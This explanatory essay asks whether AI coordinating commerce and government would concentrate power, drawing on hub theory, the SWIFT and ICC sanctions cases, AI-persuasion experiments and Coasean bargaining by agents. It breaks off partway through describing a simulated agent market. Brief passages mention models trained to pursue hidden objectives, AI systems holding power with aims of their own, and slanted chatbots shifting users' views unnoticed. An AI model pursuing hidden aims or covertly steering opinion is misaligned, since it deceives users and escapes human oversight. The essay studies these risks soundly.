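# Would AI that runs commerce, government and other institutions concentrate power, and how would that differ from earlier institutional control?

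## What does it mean for AI to run an activity, and what counts as concentrated power?

AI orchestration is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to allocate, match, schedule, decide or act across many people and organisations, rather than to advise one person. A ride-hailing app that pairs drivers with passengers is a small example. Larger ones would include software that sets prices for most shops in a city or settles a country's insurance claims. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about how power would change if such systems came to coordinate most human activity. Some expect a handful of companies or rulers to end up with control, others expect cheap AI to spread it, and others fear that people would lose it altogether. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since "AI runs it" and "power is concentrated" can each describe several different situations.

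### Advising, deciding and coordinating

When someone asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy, the AI advises. The buyer can ignore the answer or ask a friend, and nothing happens until the buyer acts.

An online shop's refund software goes further than the chatbot, which only made a suggestion, because it decides the outcome within set limits. Suppose the shop has told it to refund any purchase under £50 and pass larger claims to staff. Someone at the shop set that limit and can change it, but nobody reviews the individual claims below it.

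A ride-hailing app coordinates people. It matches drivers with passengers and sets the order of pickups and the fares, so one person's outcome depends on what the app arranges for hundreds of others. A driver who dislikes the arrangement cannot easily make a better one, because the driver does not know who else is waiting. People lose little by ignoring a chatbot, but leaving a coordinating system can mean losing contact with everyone who still uses it. This gives power to whoever runs an intermediary, meaning a system or body through which other parties must deal with one another.

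The boundaries are unclear in practice. A loan officer who reviews four hundred AI recommendations in a working day has about a minute for each, so the officer's role in the decision is mostly nominal. A chatbot that gives the same tip to a hundred million people may move a market without deciding anything for anyone. To tell who is running an activity, it helps to ask who could have produced a different outcome and what they would have had to give up to do so.

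### Power to act and power over others

Power to do something is the ability to bring about a result, such as crossing a river or feeding a city. Power over someone is the ability to change their prospects, options or beliefs. A landlord who can end a tenancy at will has power over the tenant even without ending it, and a prudent tenant acts with that possibility in mind.

AI can increase people's power to do things while also increasing the power others have over them. A translation system gives a small exporter the power to sell abroad, but if only one company supplies a good enough system, that company also gains power over the exporter. AI can therefore make everybody more capable and still concentrate power, though the added capability may well be a reason to accept some concentration.

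Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. The word "including" means the definition also covers power over people who never resist, perhaps because someone has shaped what they believe.

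Another sociologist, Michael Mann, identified four sources of social power. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from control over production, trade and livelihoods, military power from organised force, and political power from a state's authority to make and enforce rules across a territory. AI is already used in each: chatbots answer questions about elections, software sets prices, armies fly drones that steer themselves, and public agencies screen benefit claims by algorithm.

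Holders of one kind of power can often turn it into another. Money pays for election campaigns, and a government can grant a monopoly. But this conversion is unreliable. A preacher with a million followers may command no soldiers, and billionaires lose elections. People with a grievance against one kind of power have often found protection in another. For example, workers mistreated by an employer have gone to court, and critics of a government have written for privately owned newspapers. One worry about orchestration is that all four sources of power could come to depend on the same few AI systems, leaving whoever controlled those systems with no outside rival. However, AI could also spread into all four through different systems controlled by different people.

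### Concentrated ownership and concentrated decisions

Concentration of power means that fewer people have to agree before a decision that affects many can go ahead. A new road may need a council vote, a regulator's permit and the consent of thirty landowners. If a minister gains the right to order the road alone, power over roads has become more concentrated, even though nobody is richer and no land has changed hands.

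Economists more often measure something else, which is how a market divides among its sellers. Their standard tool is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It squares each seller's percentage share and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, while a market with a hundred sellers holding 1% each scores 100 × 1² = 100. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce it, which is often easier to picture.

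Now let 60 of the hundred sellers hand their pricing to one AI system, and let that system act as a single decider, choosing all sixty prices together in pursuit of one goal. The owners are the same as before, so an index of ownership still stands at 100. An index of who decides prices treats the sixty as one block with 60% of the market:

60² + 40 × 1² = 3,600 + 40 = 3,640

A market with fewer than three equal sellers would have the same score. A regulator who checked only ownership records would find a hundred independent shops.

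Ownership can also be more concentrated than pricing. If an investor buys sixty shops but leaves each manager free to set prices, with pay tied to that shop's own profit, the ownership score is 3,640 while the pricing score stays near 100 for as long as the investor keeps that arrangement. The pricing score also depends on the number of AI systems. If the sixty shops are split evenly among three rival systems, and each system sets prices for its twenty shops, the score is 3 × 20² + 40 = 1,240.

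This arithmetic assumes that shops sharing a system act as a single decider, which need not be true. Sixty shops can use the same spreadsheet program without its maker setting their prices, and an AI pricing system can work the same way. One shop tells it to clear the winter coats by February, another tells it to protect margins, and the system works out a separate answer for each from that shop's own data. There are then still a hundred deciders, so the score is still 100.

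The sixty clients come closer to being a single decision-maker if the supplier chooses the goal, uses what one client reveals to set another's price, or makes its recommendations hard to override. Clients who never change the default settings also leave part of the decision to whoever wrote those settings. A supplier that can change the system for all its clients with one update could start setting all sixty prices tomorrow, even if it sets none today. The index doesn't measure this unused power. It also doesn't apply to a ministry or an army, which has no market shares to square, so there one has to count directly how many parties must agree.

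Stead and Hobbs report that the chip designer Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. That share alone adds 83² = 6,889 points to the index. It is strong evidence about who earns money from AI and whose supply decisions matter, but no evidence about who decides what the chips compute.

### Possible holders of power, and the extreme case

If AI systems ran an activity, power over it could lie with developers, operators, governments, the AI systems themselves, or no one. Developers are organisations that train AI models and can change or withdraw them. Operators are organisations, such as banks or hospitals, that deploy AI systems to run an activity. A government may be an operator itself, or may command developers and operators through law, contract or force. The AI systems would hold power if they pursued aims of their own and people could not stop them.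 No one would hold power if many AI systems, reacting to one another, produced a result that none of them chose and none could undo, as drivers do in a traffic jam but on a larger scale.

Several parties can share power over one activity. A hospital may set the rules its software uses to rank patients on a waiting list, while a developer can alter the underlying model and a government can amend the law that governs its use. Which of them has the power then depends on who prevails when they disagree.

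*Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers only power held by humans. It acknowledges that this can't be cleanly separated from power held by AI systems, since many scenarios involve some of both. It also distinguishes extreme power concentration from gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces people in them, without anyone seizing power. Gradual disempowerment could leave a few people in charge, or nobody.

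Extreme power concentration means that a very small group can make nearly all important decisions without an effective check. Of the two published definitions, the one from 80,000 Hours describes a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs instead set three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

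A company that could dictate terms to every government but so far leaves them alone would come close to the case that 80,000 Hours fears, because it has the ability. It would not yet meet Stead and Hobbs's conditions, because it has disempowered nobody. Their test fits the harm better but is harder to apply in time, since entrenchment becomes certain only once attempts to reverse it have failed. Counting the people who must agree is worthwhile because it can show a shift in power earlier.

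On either definition, the world is far from the extreme. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but more than two billion live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Walmart, the largest company by revenue in its figures, takes in about 0.6%, and even that overstates Walmart's share of output because revenue includes the cost of goods that other firms made. 80,000 Hours also argues that capturing one government would not be enough to reach the extreme, because no single institution today makes all of the important decisions.

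### How much AI runs in late 2026

In the latest Census Bureau data, 25.0% of US establishments use AI for something, and 28.2% expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The share was 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so it has risen quickly.

However, a business needs very little AI use to answer "yes". The Bureau asks whether it used AI in any of its functions during the last two weeks, so one employee using AI to polish one advertisement is enough. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau widened the question in November 2025, having previously asked only about producing goods or services. Since 19 October 2026, after an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", formerly known as AI.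 Willison's averages to early October show 41% of firms with at least 250 employees using AI, against 23% of those with one to four.

How firms use AI is more informative than how many use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 US businesses. Of those that used AI, 52% did so in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. They used it least in distribution, production and sourcing, where a firm has to coordinate with suppliers and carriers. Two thirds of the adopters used AI only to help with tasks that people still did.

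Employees report a similar pattern. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an ongoing survey of US workers, 16% used AI daily in August 2026 and 53% used it at least a few times a year. In May, only 14% of workers at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate. So far, AI has changed individual tasks more than how employees work together.

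Surveys of managers produce much higher figures. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) find that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one function. But more than a third of the respondents work for companies with over $1 billion in revenue, as IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* points out, whereas the Census figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. The result also depends heavily on whether firms or individuals are counted. For the end of 2025, Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, gives figures of 18% for firms and 41% for individuals using generative AI for work.

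McKinsey's survey comes closest to measuring orchestration because it covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Forty per cent of respondents at large companies say their organisation is scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies has stayed at 22%. The shares for individual functions are lower, ranging from 3% in manufacturing to 12% in IT, according to IDM.

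The public uses AI mostly for advice. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people worldwide. At the same event, OpenAI introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, which moves some of those users from receiving advice towards having software act for them.

AI is therefore far from running most human activity. But these surveys count users, which is a weak guide to power because it leaves out how many decisions the software makes and how many clients share a supplier. Some respondents probably also forget the older matching and ranking software that has coordinated ride-hailing, online advertising and shopping for years. A system with a small share of all activity could still matter greatly if the rest depended on it.

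### Three grades of evidence

Much of this subject lies in the future, so the strength of the support for claims about it varies widely. A mechanism is observed if it has already worked in real institutions, as with Nvidia's hold on the sale of AI chips. A mechanism is experimental if researchers have produced it in a test or simulation. For example, developers can train a model to pursue a hidden objective, which 80,000 Hours considers a proof of concept, though it says the examples so far are basic and easy to detect. A mechanism is argued if only reasoning supports it, as with the idea that one country or company might use a lead in AI to outgrow the rest of the world combined.

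The grade applies to a mechanism at a particular scale. Software that sets rents in one city is an observed case for that city, but only part of an argument about a national economy. Experiments show that something can happen under test conditions, but usually don't establish how often it would happen elsewhere. An argued mechanism may still deserve attention when its premises are plausible and the harm would be hard to undo, but the conclusion then depends entirely on those premises, and a reader who rejects one of them can reasonably reject it.

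## How does running the system through which others deal give power over them?

The owner of a ride-hailing app can send a driver fewer requests, hide the destination until the driver accepts, or close the account. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) calls such software an algorithmic intermediary, meaning that people communicate or trade through it and it can adjust their dealings as they happen. His examples include search engines, dating apps and the tools that monitor warehouse workers. An AI tool that helps a judge decide on bail is not an algorithmic intermediary, because it doesn't connect the judge with anyone.

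### Power over, between and through

Whoever designs or deploys an intermediary gains power over the people it connects. A marketplace's search ranking can determine whether a seller succeeds or fails, and a ban can cut the seller off from every customer who shops there. The design also limits what users can do to one another, down to whether a reader can reply to a post or only "like" it.

An intermediary also changes the power that users have over one another. A platform that lets any stranger message any user gives harassers power over their targets, whether or not the company intends it. Lazar suspects that most of the harms people blame on "the algorithm" come from other users, who reach their victims through it.

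Power through an intermediary works more slowly. As people deal with one another through the same software for years, their habits and institutions change to suit it. Lazar points to markets that now follow a platform's design more than any statute, and to changes in political debate, friendship and dating. He adds that the results rarely match what the designers wanted, because users resist and find their own uses for the software. This power is therefore hard to direct, and it is also hard to measure because nobody can observe the same society without the software.

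### Removing an option instead of punishing its use

Lazar distinguishes two kinds of power over how people deal with one another. Extrinsic power sets conditions from outside, as laws and city walls do, and people interact within them. Intermediary power shapes interactions from within, because the intermediary carries each message or transaction and determines what form it can take. He compares extrinsic power to the banks of a river and intermediary power to the bonds between the water's molecules.

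Software can block behaviour that a law, such as one against assault, would only punish afterwards. In Meta's virtual world, Horizon, the software keeps users' avatars about four feet apart so that nobody can grope another person's avatar. This works without anyone having to catch an offender or prove an offence. Digital locks on films work in the same way, as do the filters and training that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. Lazar argues that the real target of this training is the user, who loses the option of getting such instructions, although AI companies usually describe it as a way of governing the model.

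Preventing a violation protects victims better than a trial does, but being able to break a rule is sometimes useful. A driver who speeds to a hospital can explain the emergency to a judge, but a driver whose car cannot exceed the limit doesn't have that choice. Software makes an exception only if someone thought of it beforehand and built it in, so a copyright filter that can't recognise parody will block it along with piracy.

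However, software can remove an option only within the system it runs. If one site blocks a user's video, the user can post it on another site, provided one with an audience exists.

Brokers, matchmakers and bureaucracies had intermediary power long before computers. Lazar sees software as new because it can both adapt to each of a billion users and change for all of them at once. A language or a legal system shapes millions of lives, but it changes slowly and no single person controls it. A human broker can adapt to each client, but has few clients. Lazar's example is Mark Zuckerberg's decision to alter Facebook's News Feed so that divisive political posts would spread less. A government that wanted the same result by law would have needed a legislature's consent, officials to enforce the rule and a public willing to comply.

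### Hubs that can watch and cut off

Lazar writes mainly about companies and their users. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) developed a related theory of how a state can coerce people who live abroad and may never deal with it directly.

Their theory starts with the shape of networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. A node's degree is its number of ties, and a hub is a node with far more ties than most. Hubs save effort by reducing the number of ties needed. Connecting 1,000 banks directly to one another would take 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 lines, while connecting them through one central exchange takes 1,000.

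Once a hub exists, it tends to grow. In the simplest models, a newcomer is more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties:

probability of joining node i = (ties of node i) ÷ (sum of all nodes' ties)

If ten banks each have a single tie, to the same hub, the hub has ten ties and the banks have one each, for a total of twenty. A newcomer then joins the hub with probability 10/20 and any particular bank with probability 1/20. Farrell and Newman add that many services become more useful as more people use them, and that central nodes learn more than others do. A better product is therefore not enough for a challenger, which must also persuade many users to move at about the same time.

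A state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect information from the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect, and threatening to do so is often enough. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines such interdependence in terms of the bargaining advantage an actor can gain from its position in a network.

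The controller of a hub can interrupt dealings between two outsiders, whereas a rich country that closes its market, or a supplier that stops selling to a dependent customer, cuts off only its own trade. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America. Those penalties mattered largely because of America's place in the financial network.

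Farrell and Newman argue that finance and the internet became more centralised, contrary to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's expectation that networks would spread power. Keohane and Nye had argued that different hubs would balance one another and that newer links would gradually fill the gaps that made some countries dependent. Farrell and Newman limit their claim to the short to medium term and exclude goods that many suppliers sell without any shared infrastructure.

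### SWIFT: seeing payments and stopping them

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, or SWIFT, is a cooperative in Belgium that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments but doesn't hold the money. NSI's *Weaponized Interdependence*, a summary of a talk by Newman, puts SWIFT's traffic at almost 30 million transactions a day.

SWIFT is a real example of both effects. After the September 2001 attacks, American agencies used intelligence from SWIFT to target organisations that funded terrorist groups, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. In 2012 the United States and Europe coerced SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks. The banks kept their deposits and staff but lost the normal means of arranging payments with foreign banks.

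SWIFT's managers had built a convenient message service. The governments with authority over them turned it into an instrument of foreign policy, so those governments gained power from the hub rather than SWIFT itself. Farrell and Newman concluded that the United States and its allies could both watch financial traffic and cut it off, but only if they agreed. For internet communications, they found that the United States could make hub companies supply information without any ally's consent, but lacked the domestic institutions to have another state cut out of the network.

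### The prosecutor's email

A smaller case in 2025 involved ordinary office software. On 6 February, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave crimes. American companies that serve a sanctioned person risk civil fines or criminal penalties, including up to twenty years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info.

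That May, the Associated Press reported that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Staff said banks in Britain had also blocked his accounts.

Microsoft gave a different account. It said it had been in touch with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

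These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the staff were talking about Khan's account and Microsoft about its service to the whole court, which did continue. Who disconnected Khan is still disputed. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made the decision. He said that customers switch their own users on and off, as Parliament's digital service does. The transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) shows that the MPs were unconvinced. Martin Wrigley objected that Khan had no reason to give up his own account, and that Microsoft had been obliged to follow the sanction. Microsoft later asked for the record of Milward's evidence to be changed, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so his testimony is weak evidence of who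 disconnected Khan.

Whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account matters a great deal to other customers, who want to know whether a supplier might act without consulting them. It matters less to hub theory, because either way a sanction issued in the United States deprived an official in The Hague of his email, and it could do so because the court depended on an American supplier. American law worked either through Microsoft or through the staff's fear of losing the rest of their service, in which case nobody in Washington or at Microsoft had to touch the account.

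The damage was limited, however. Khan found another provider. The prosecutor's office slowed down in the first months while staff worked out what the sanctions allowed, but Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar quoted in the Justice Info article, said investigations had not stopped. The article also describes a risk of overcompliance, in which suppliers cancel more than the law requires because the rules are unclear and the penalties are severe.

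### Aladdin: much money, but whose decisions?

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, also runs Aladdin, a platform that investors use to analyse risk, trade and handle the paperwork. Lazar calls it the quintessential algorithmic intermediary. He writes, citing a 2018 source, that it manages $22 trillion of assets, and he considers this clear evidence of structural power.

Here "manages" means that assets worth $22 trillion are on the platform, including those of BlackRock's clients as well as its own funds. A pension fund can use Aladdin to check its risks and still choose every share itself, just as the shops in the earlier pricing example could share a program and still set their own prices. If clients generally do that, BlackRock controls far less than $22 trillion.

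BlackRock might still have power over those clients in other ways. It could learn what they hold, if the contracts and the technical design let it read their data. A client that lost access to the system would keep its investments but might struggle to trade or value them until it had a replacement. BlackRock's modelling choices could also move the market. If an update raised the estimated risk of a certain kind of bond, and a hundred clients had rules against holding too much risk, many of them would sell in the same week without anyone at BlackRock telling them to.

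That last mechanism is inferred rather than observed. Testing it would require records of how often clients depart from the model's estimates and whether their trades cluster after an update. The platform's size shows how far such an effect could spread if it exists, but not that BlackRock decides what its clients buy.

### Influence over what people believe

An intermediary can also change what people want before they deal with anyone. A search engine that ranks one clinic first may send patients there without blocking the others. This is power over people too. Chatbots now summarise the news and compare products, so it matters how far they can move opinion.

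The largest experiments on AI persuasion measured political views. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion about 41% more than a short written message did. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual made much less difference. The most persuasive set-up moved opinion about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

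Views about candidates were harder to shift, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations took place about two months before the 2024 election, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

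People in those studies were talking to an open advocate. Slanted advice is closer to what an intermediary could do unnoticed. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans form opinions on unfamiliar policies and divide a city's budget while using a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or had no added slant. Members of both parties moved towards a slanted chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) tested slanted autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Participants' own views shifted towards the suggestions. Most didn't notice the slant, and warning them about it did not prevent the shift.

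These results are good evidence that AI can change what people tell a survey soon after using it, but much weaker evidence about elections or whole societies. The participants had agreed to spend time with the AI and usually heard no rival argument in the same sitting. The researchers recorded attitudes and intentions, not votes. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. But no experiment has followed a population that relied on one slanted assistant for years.

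The case for a society-wide effect therefore depends on many small effects adding up. Lazar (2024) points out in *Automatic Authorities* that a tiny influence over each person can amount to great power over a group. In an evenly divided electorate of 10 million, an assistant that switched one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other would change 50,000 votes and create a margin of 100,000. The effects add up this way only if they all push in the same direction. The effects of several popular assistants with different slants might largely cancel out, but a single dominant assistant's influence would not be offset in this way.

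### When a hub gives control

A hub gives its operator little control over people who have good substitutes for it. Khan could replace his email because other companies offer the same service and messages pass freely between them. An Iranian bank could not replace SWIFT so easily, because the banks it wanted to reach still used SWIFT.

Even where a substitute exists, moving to it can be slow and expensive. The ICC confirmed in October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (September 2026) reported that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software. The change took nearly a year, even though the court had an urgent reason to leave. It also solved only part of the problem, because the prosecutor's office had a five-year contract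 with an American company for the platform it uses to analyse evidence.

Lazar rejects the argument that users consent to a platform's rules because nobody has to use it. As MacInnes summarises his reply in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, most people can no longer reasonably do without these systems, and those who do still live with their effects on everyone else. Lazar is also unpersuaded by appeals to competition, because one platform's good conduct does not excuse another's bad conduct. That may be right as a point about justice, but in practice a threat of exclusion is much weaker when users can move to a rival.

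The controller must also be willing to act. Milward told the MPs that a company which willingly cut off its customers would not be in business for long. That risk discourages a company from cutting people off at random, but it is less of a deterrent to singling out a particular customer. Smith, Microsoft's president, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press allegations prompted a review. No government had ordered it to, and Smith wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Governments also have reason to hesitate, because each use of a chokepoint encourages other customers to look for alternatives.

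Lastly, the controller needs the legal freedom to act. On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions from individual ICC officials to the court itself, as Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported. Thorne had expected a step like this to bring the court to a halt. But the Treasury also issued a licence that allows the court's essential operations to continue for 180 days, and another for telecommunications and enterprise software, whose title appears in Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026). Washington had gained the legal means to cut off the court's American software but chose to leave it running for now. Three of the court's judges are suing to overturn their sanctions and the executive order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. If they succeed, the American companies will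 remain as central to the network as before, but the government will lose its present legal basis for using them against the court.

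## In commerce, would AI agents concentrate control or spread it?

A bicycle maker that needs brackets can make them in its own workshop or buy them from a supplier. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms do so much work themselves when a market could supply most of it. He answered that using a market has costs, because somebody has to find suppliers, compare prices, negotiate a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Firms exist where organising the work internally costs less. Much of the work of using a market is office work that AI agents may soon do very cheaply, so Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect the balance between what firms make and what they buy to change, but do not say in which direction.

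### Make or buy

Suppose a bracket costs 100 to make in-house, plus 15 for managers to coordinate the work. A specialist supplier charges 95, but dealing with it costs another 25. AI could reduce either of these extra costs, which economists call frictions.

| | Make | Buy | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 + 15 = 115 | 95 + 25 = 120 | Make |
| AI cuts both frictions by 80% | 100 + 3 = 103 | 95 + 5 = 100 | Buy |
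| AI cuts internal friction by 80%, external by 40% | 100 + 3 = 103 | 95 + 15 = 110 | Make |

Because the supplier's price is 5 lower, the firm buys whenever dealing with the supplier costs less than 5 more than managing the work itself. If AI cuts the cost of managing the work to 3, the firm buys only if the cost of dealing with the supplier falls below 8, a cut of more than 68%. Coase's theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether AI would make firms larger or smaller.

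AI agents could either spread control or concentrate it. In this example, dealing with outsiders costs more to begin with, so AI has more to save there. But a firm can give one AI system access to all its records and tell its staff to use it, while a supplier's agent works for the supplier and has reasons to withhold information.

Control could be concentrated even if firms were smaller. The bicycle maker might close its workshop and buy from forty small suppliers, but find all of them through one AI marketplace. There would be more independent firms than before, but the marketplace's owner could cut any of them off.

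### Bargaining by agent

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier makes the most ambitious argument that AI agents would spread control. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that governments often step in because the people affected by a decision cannot find one another and strike a deal. If everyone had an agent that knew their preferences and could bargain at almost no cost, they could settle many of these conflicts themselves. A delivery lorry's agent would pay to enter a street where a child has asthma, or choose another route. The agents of 10,000 residents near a factory could immediately form a bloc and name a single price for accepting more pollution.

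Those residents have little influence today, largely because organising them costs too much. With agents, the factory would need the consent of thousands of people who previously had no say, which would spread control.

However, a person whose consent is necessary can also block a deal for everyone else until their demands are met. Krier's remedy is a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept and software turns the entries into one offer to the developer. Krier says that homeowners don't benefit from exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and the deal fails if that price is too high.

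That is true for most members but not all. Suppose three homeowners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000. If all three must agree and all receive the same sum, the developer has to pay £30,000 each, or £90,000 in total. The owner who would take £10,000 gains nothing by claiming £15,000. But the owner who would take £30,000 sets the price for everyone, and by claiming £40,000 she raises the total to £120,000. A developer willing to pay £130,000 would still accept. The owner doesn't know the developer's limit, so overclaiming is risky, but the risk may well be worth taking.

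Krier also suggests a recurring tax on the price an owner claims, which would make exaggeration expensive. Somebody would have to set and collect that tax. Krier accepts that the state must also enforce contracts and decide who starts with which rights. If the factory starts with a right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and if the residents start with a right to clean air, the factory must pay them for permission to pollute. Agents would make either bargain easier to reach, but the residents would have no more money to bargain with. A poor farmer may sell such a right for very little because he needs the cash.

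### Better agents for richer parties

Krier expects people's agents to be of similar quality, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and proposes public "agent vouchers" for people who could not afford an agent. Shahidi and colleagues agree that copying software costs almost nothing, but add that an agent's price could rise with the stakes if more computing power makes it perform better. They expect the benefit of extra computing power to level off.

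In a negotiation, though, a small advantage over the other side can be worth a lot to someone who negotiates often. A landlord with 5,000 flats whose agent wins an extra £5 a month on each lease gains £300,000 a year, and can afford a very good agent. Each tenant loses only £60 a year and has no reason to spend more than that on a better one. The tenants could match the landlord by pooling their money. Krier's argument is most persuasive here, because agents should make pooling much easier. But the tenants would need agents that could find one another, and a marketplace that allowed them to bargain as a group.

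### Open networks and closed markets

On an open network, any agent could deal with any other, much as any web browser can open any website. In a closed market, one company would supply the agents or admit them, decide which businesses they could reach, and probably sell priority in the rankings, as search engines and app stores do now. An open network would require rival companies and governments to agree on technical standards and some way to recognise fraudsters. A company that runs a closed market can screen sellers and compensate customers when an agent makes a mistake. Many people would reasonably choose the closed market for that protection, even if they disliked the owner's power.

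Shahidi and colleagues draw a related distinction between "bring-your-own" agents, which a customer takes from shop to shop, and "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors. A bowling-shoe agent can use the platform's private data and may work better there, but it may also steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. Platforms that prefer their own agents can slow or block the ones customers bring. But they also have a reason to admit them, because the customer then pays for the computing.

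Few people will build their own agent, so even a bring-your-own agent comes from a company. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents from OpenAI and Google that can order groceries, fill in forms and book flights. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a way to buy products inside ChatGPT.

If many people let such agents shop for them, some power would move from online marketplaces to the companies that supply the agents. A marketplace could no longer rely on its page layout to sell things, because the customer would never see the page. OpenAI or Google could influence which shops the agent visits and what it counts as a good offer. Competition between suppliers would limit this power if users could easily switch. Krier expects switching costs to approach zero. But an agent that has learned a family's tastes and has access to its accounts may be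 harder to replace than a search engine, unless the family can transfer that information to a new agent.

### Markets that only agents could run

Agents could also make it practical to replace a platform's rankings with a published rule. One such rule is the matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley devised in 1962. Each worker applies to their favourite employer, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and the process repeats until nobody has a new application to make. At the end, no worker and employer would both rather be matched with each other than keep the matches they have.

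The procedure requires each side to rank its options, and nobody wants to rank 2,000 employers. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could produce the ranking from a conversation about what the person wants. A job site's owner would then lose much of its control over who sees which vacancy. Whoever ran the matching would still have a detailed record of what everyone wanted, so people would need some assurance about its use.

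AI agents also cause congestion. When a tailored job application takes no effort to write, employers receive too many and find it harder to pick out the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees, limits and identity checks. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI systems for reading their pages. These defences are sensible, but they give gatekeepers a new role in markets where agents were supposed to make them unnecessary.

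### What shopping agents choose

At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. In its larger version, 100 customers wanted particular dishes or building services, and 300 businesses offered them. The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

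Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value was twice the average price of the items. If a customer wanted live music and a meal with an average price of $20, finding both for $18 scored 40 − 18 = 22. Spending $12 at a restaurant without music scored 0 − 12 = −12.

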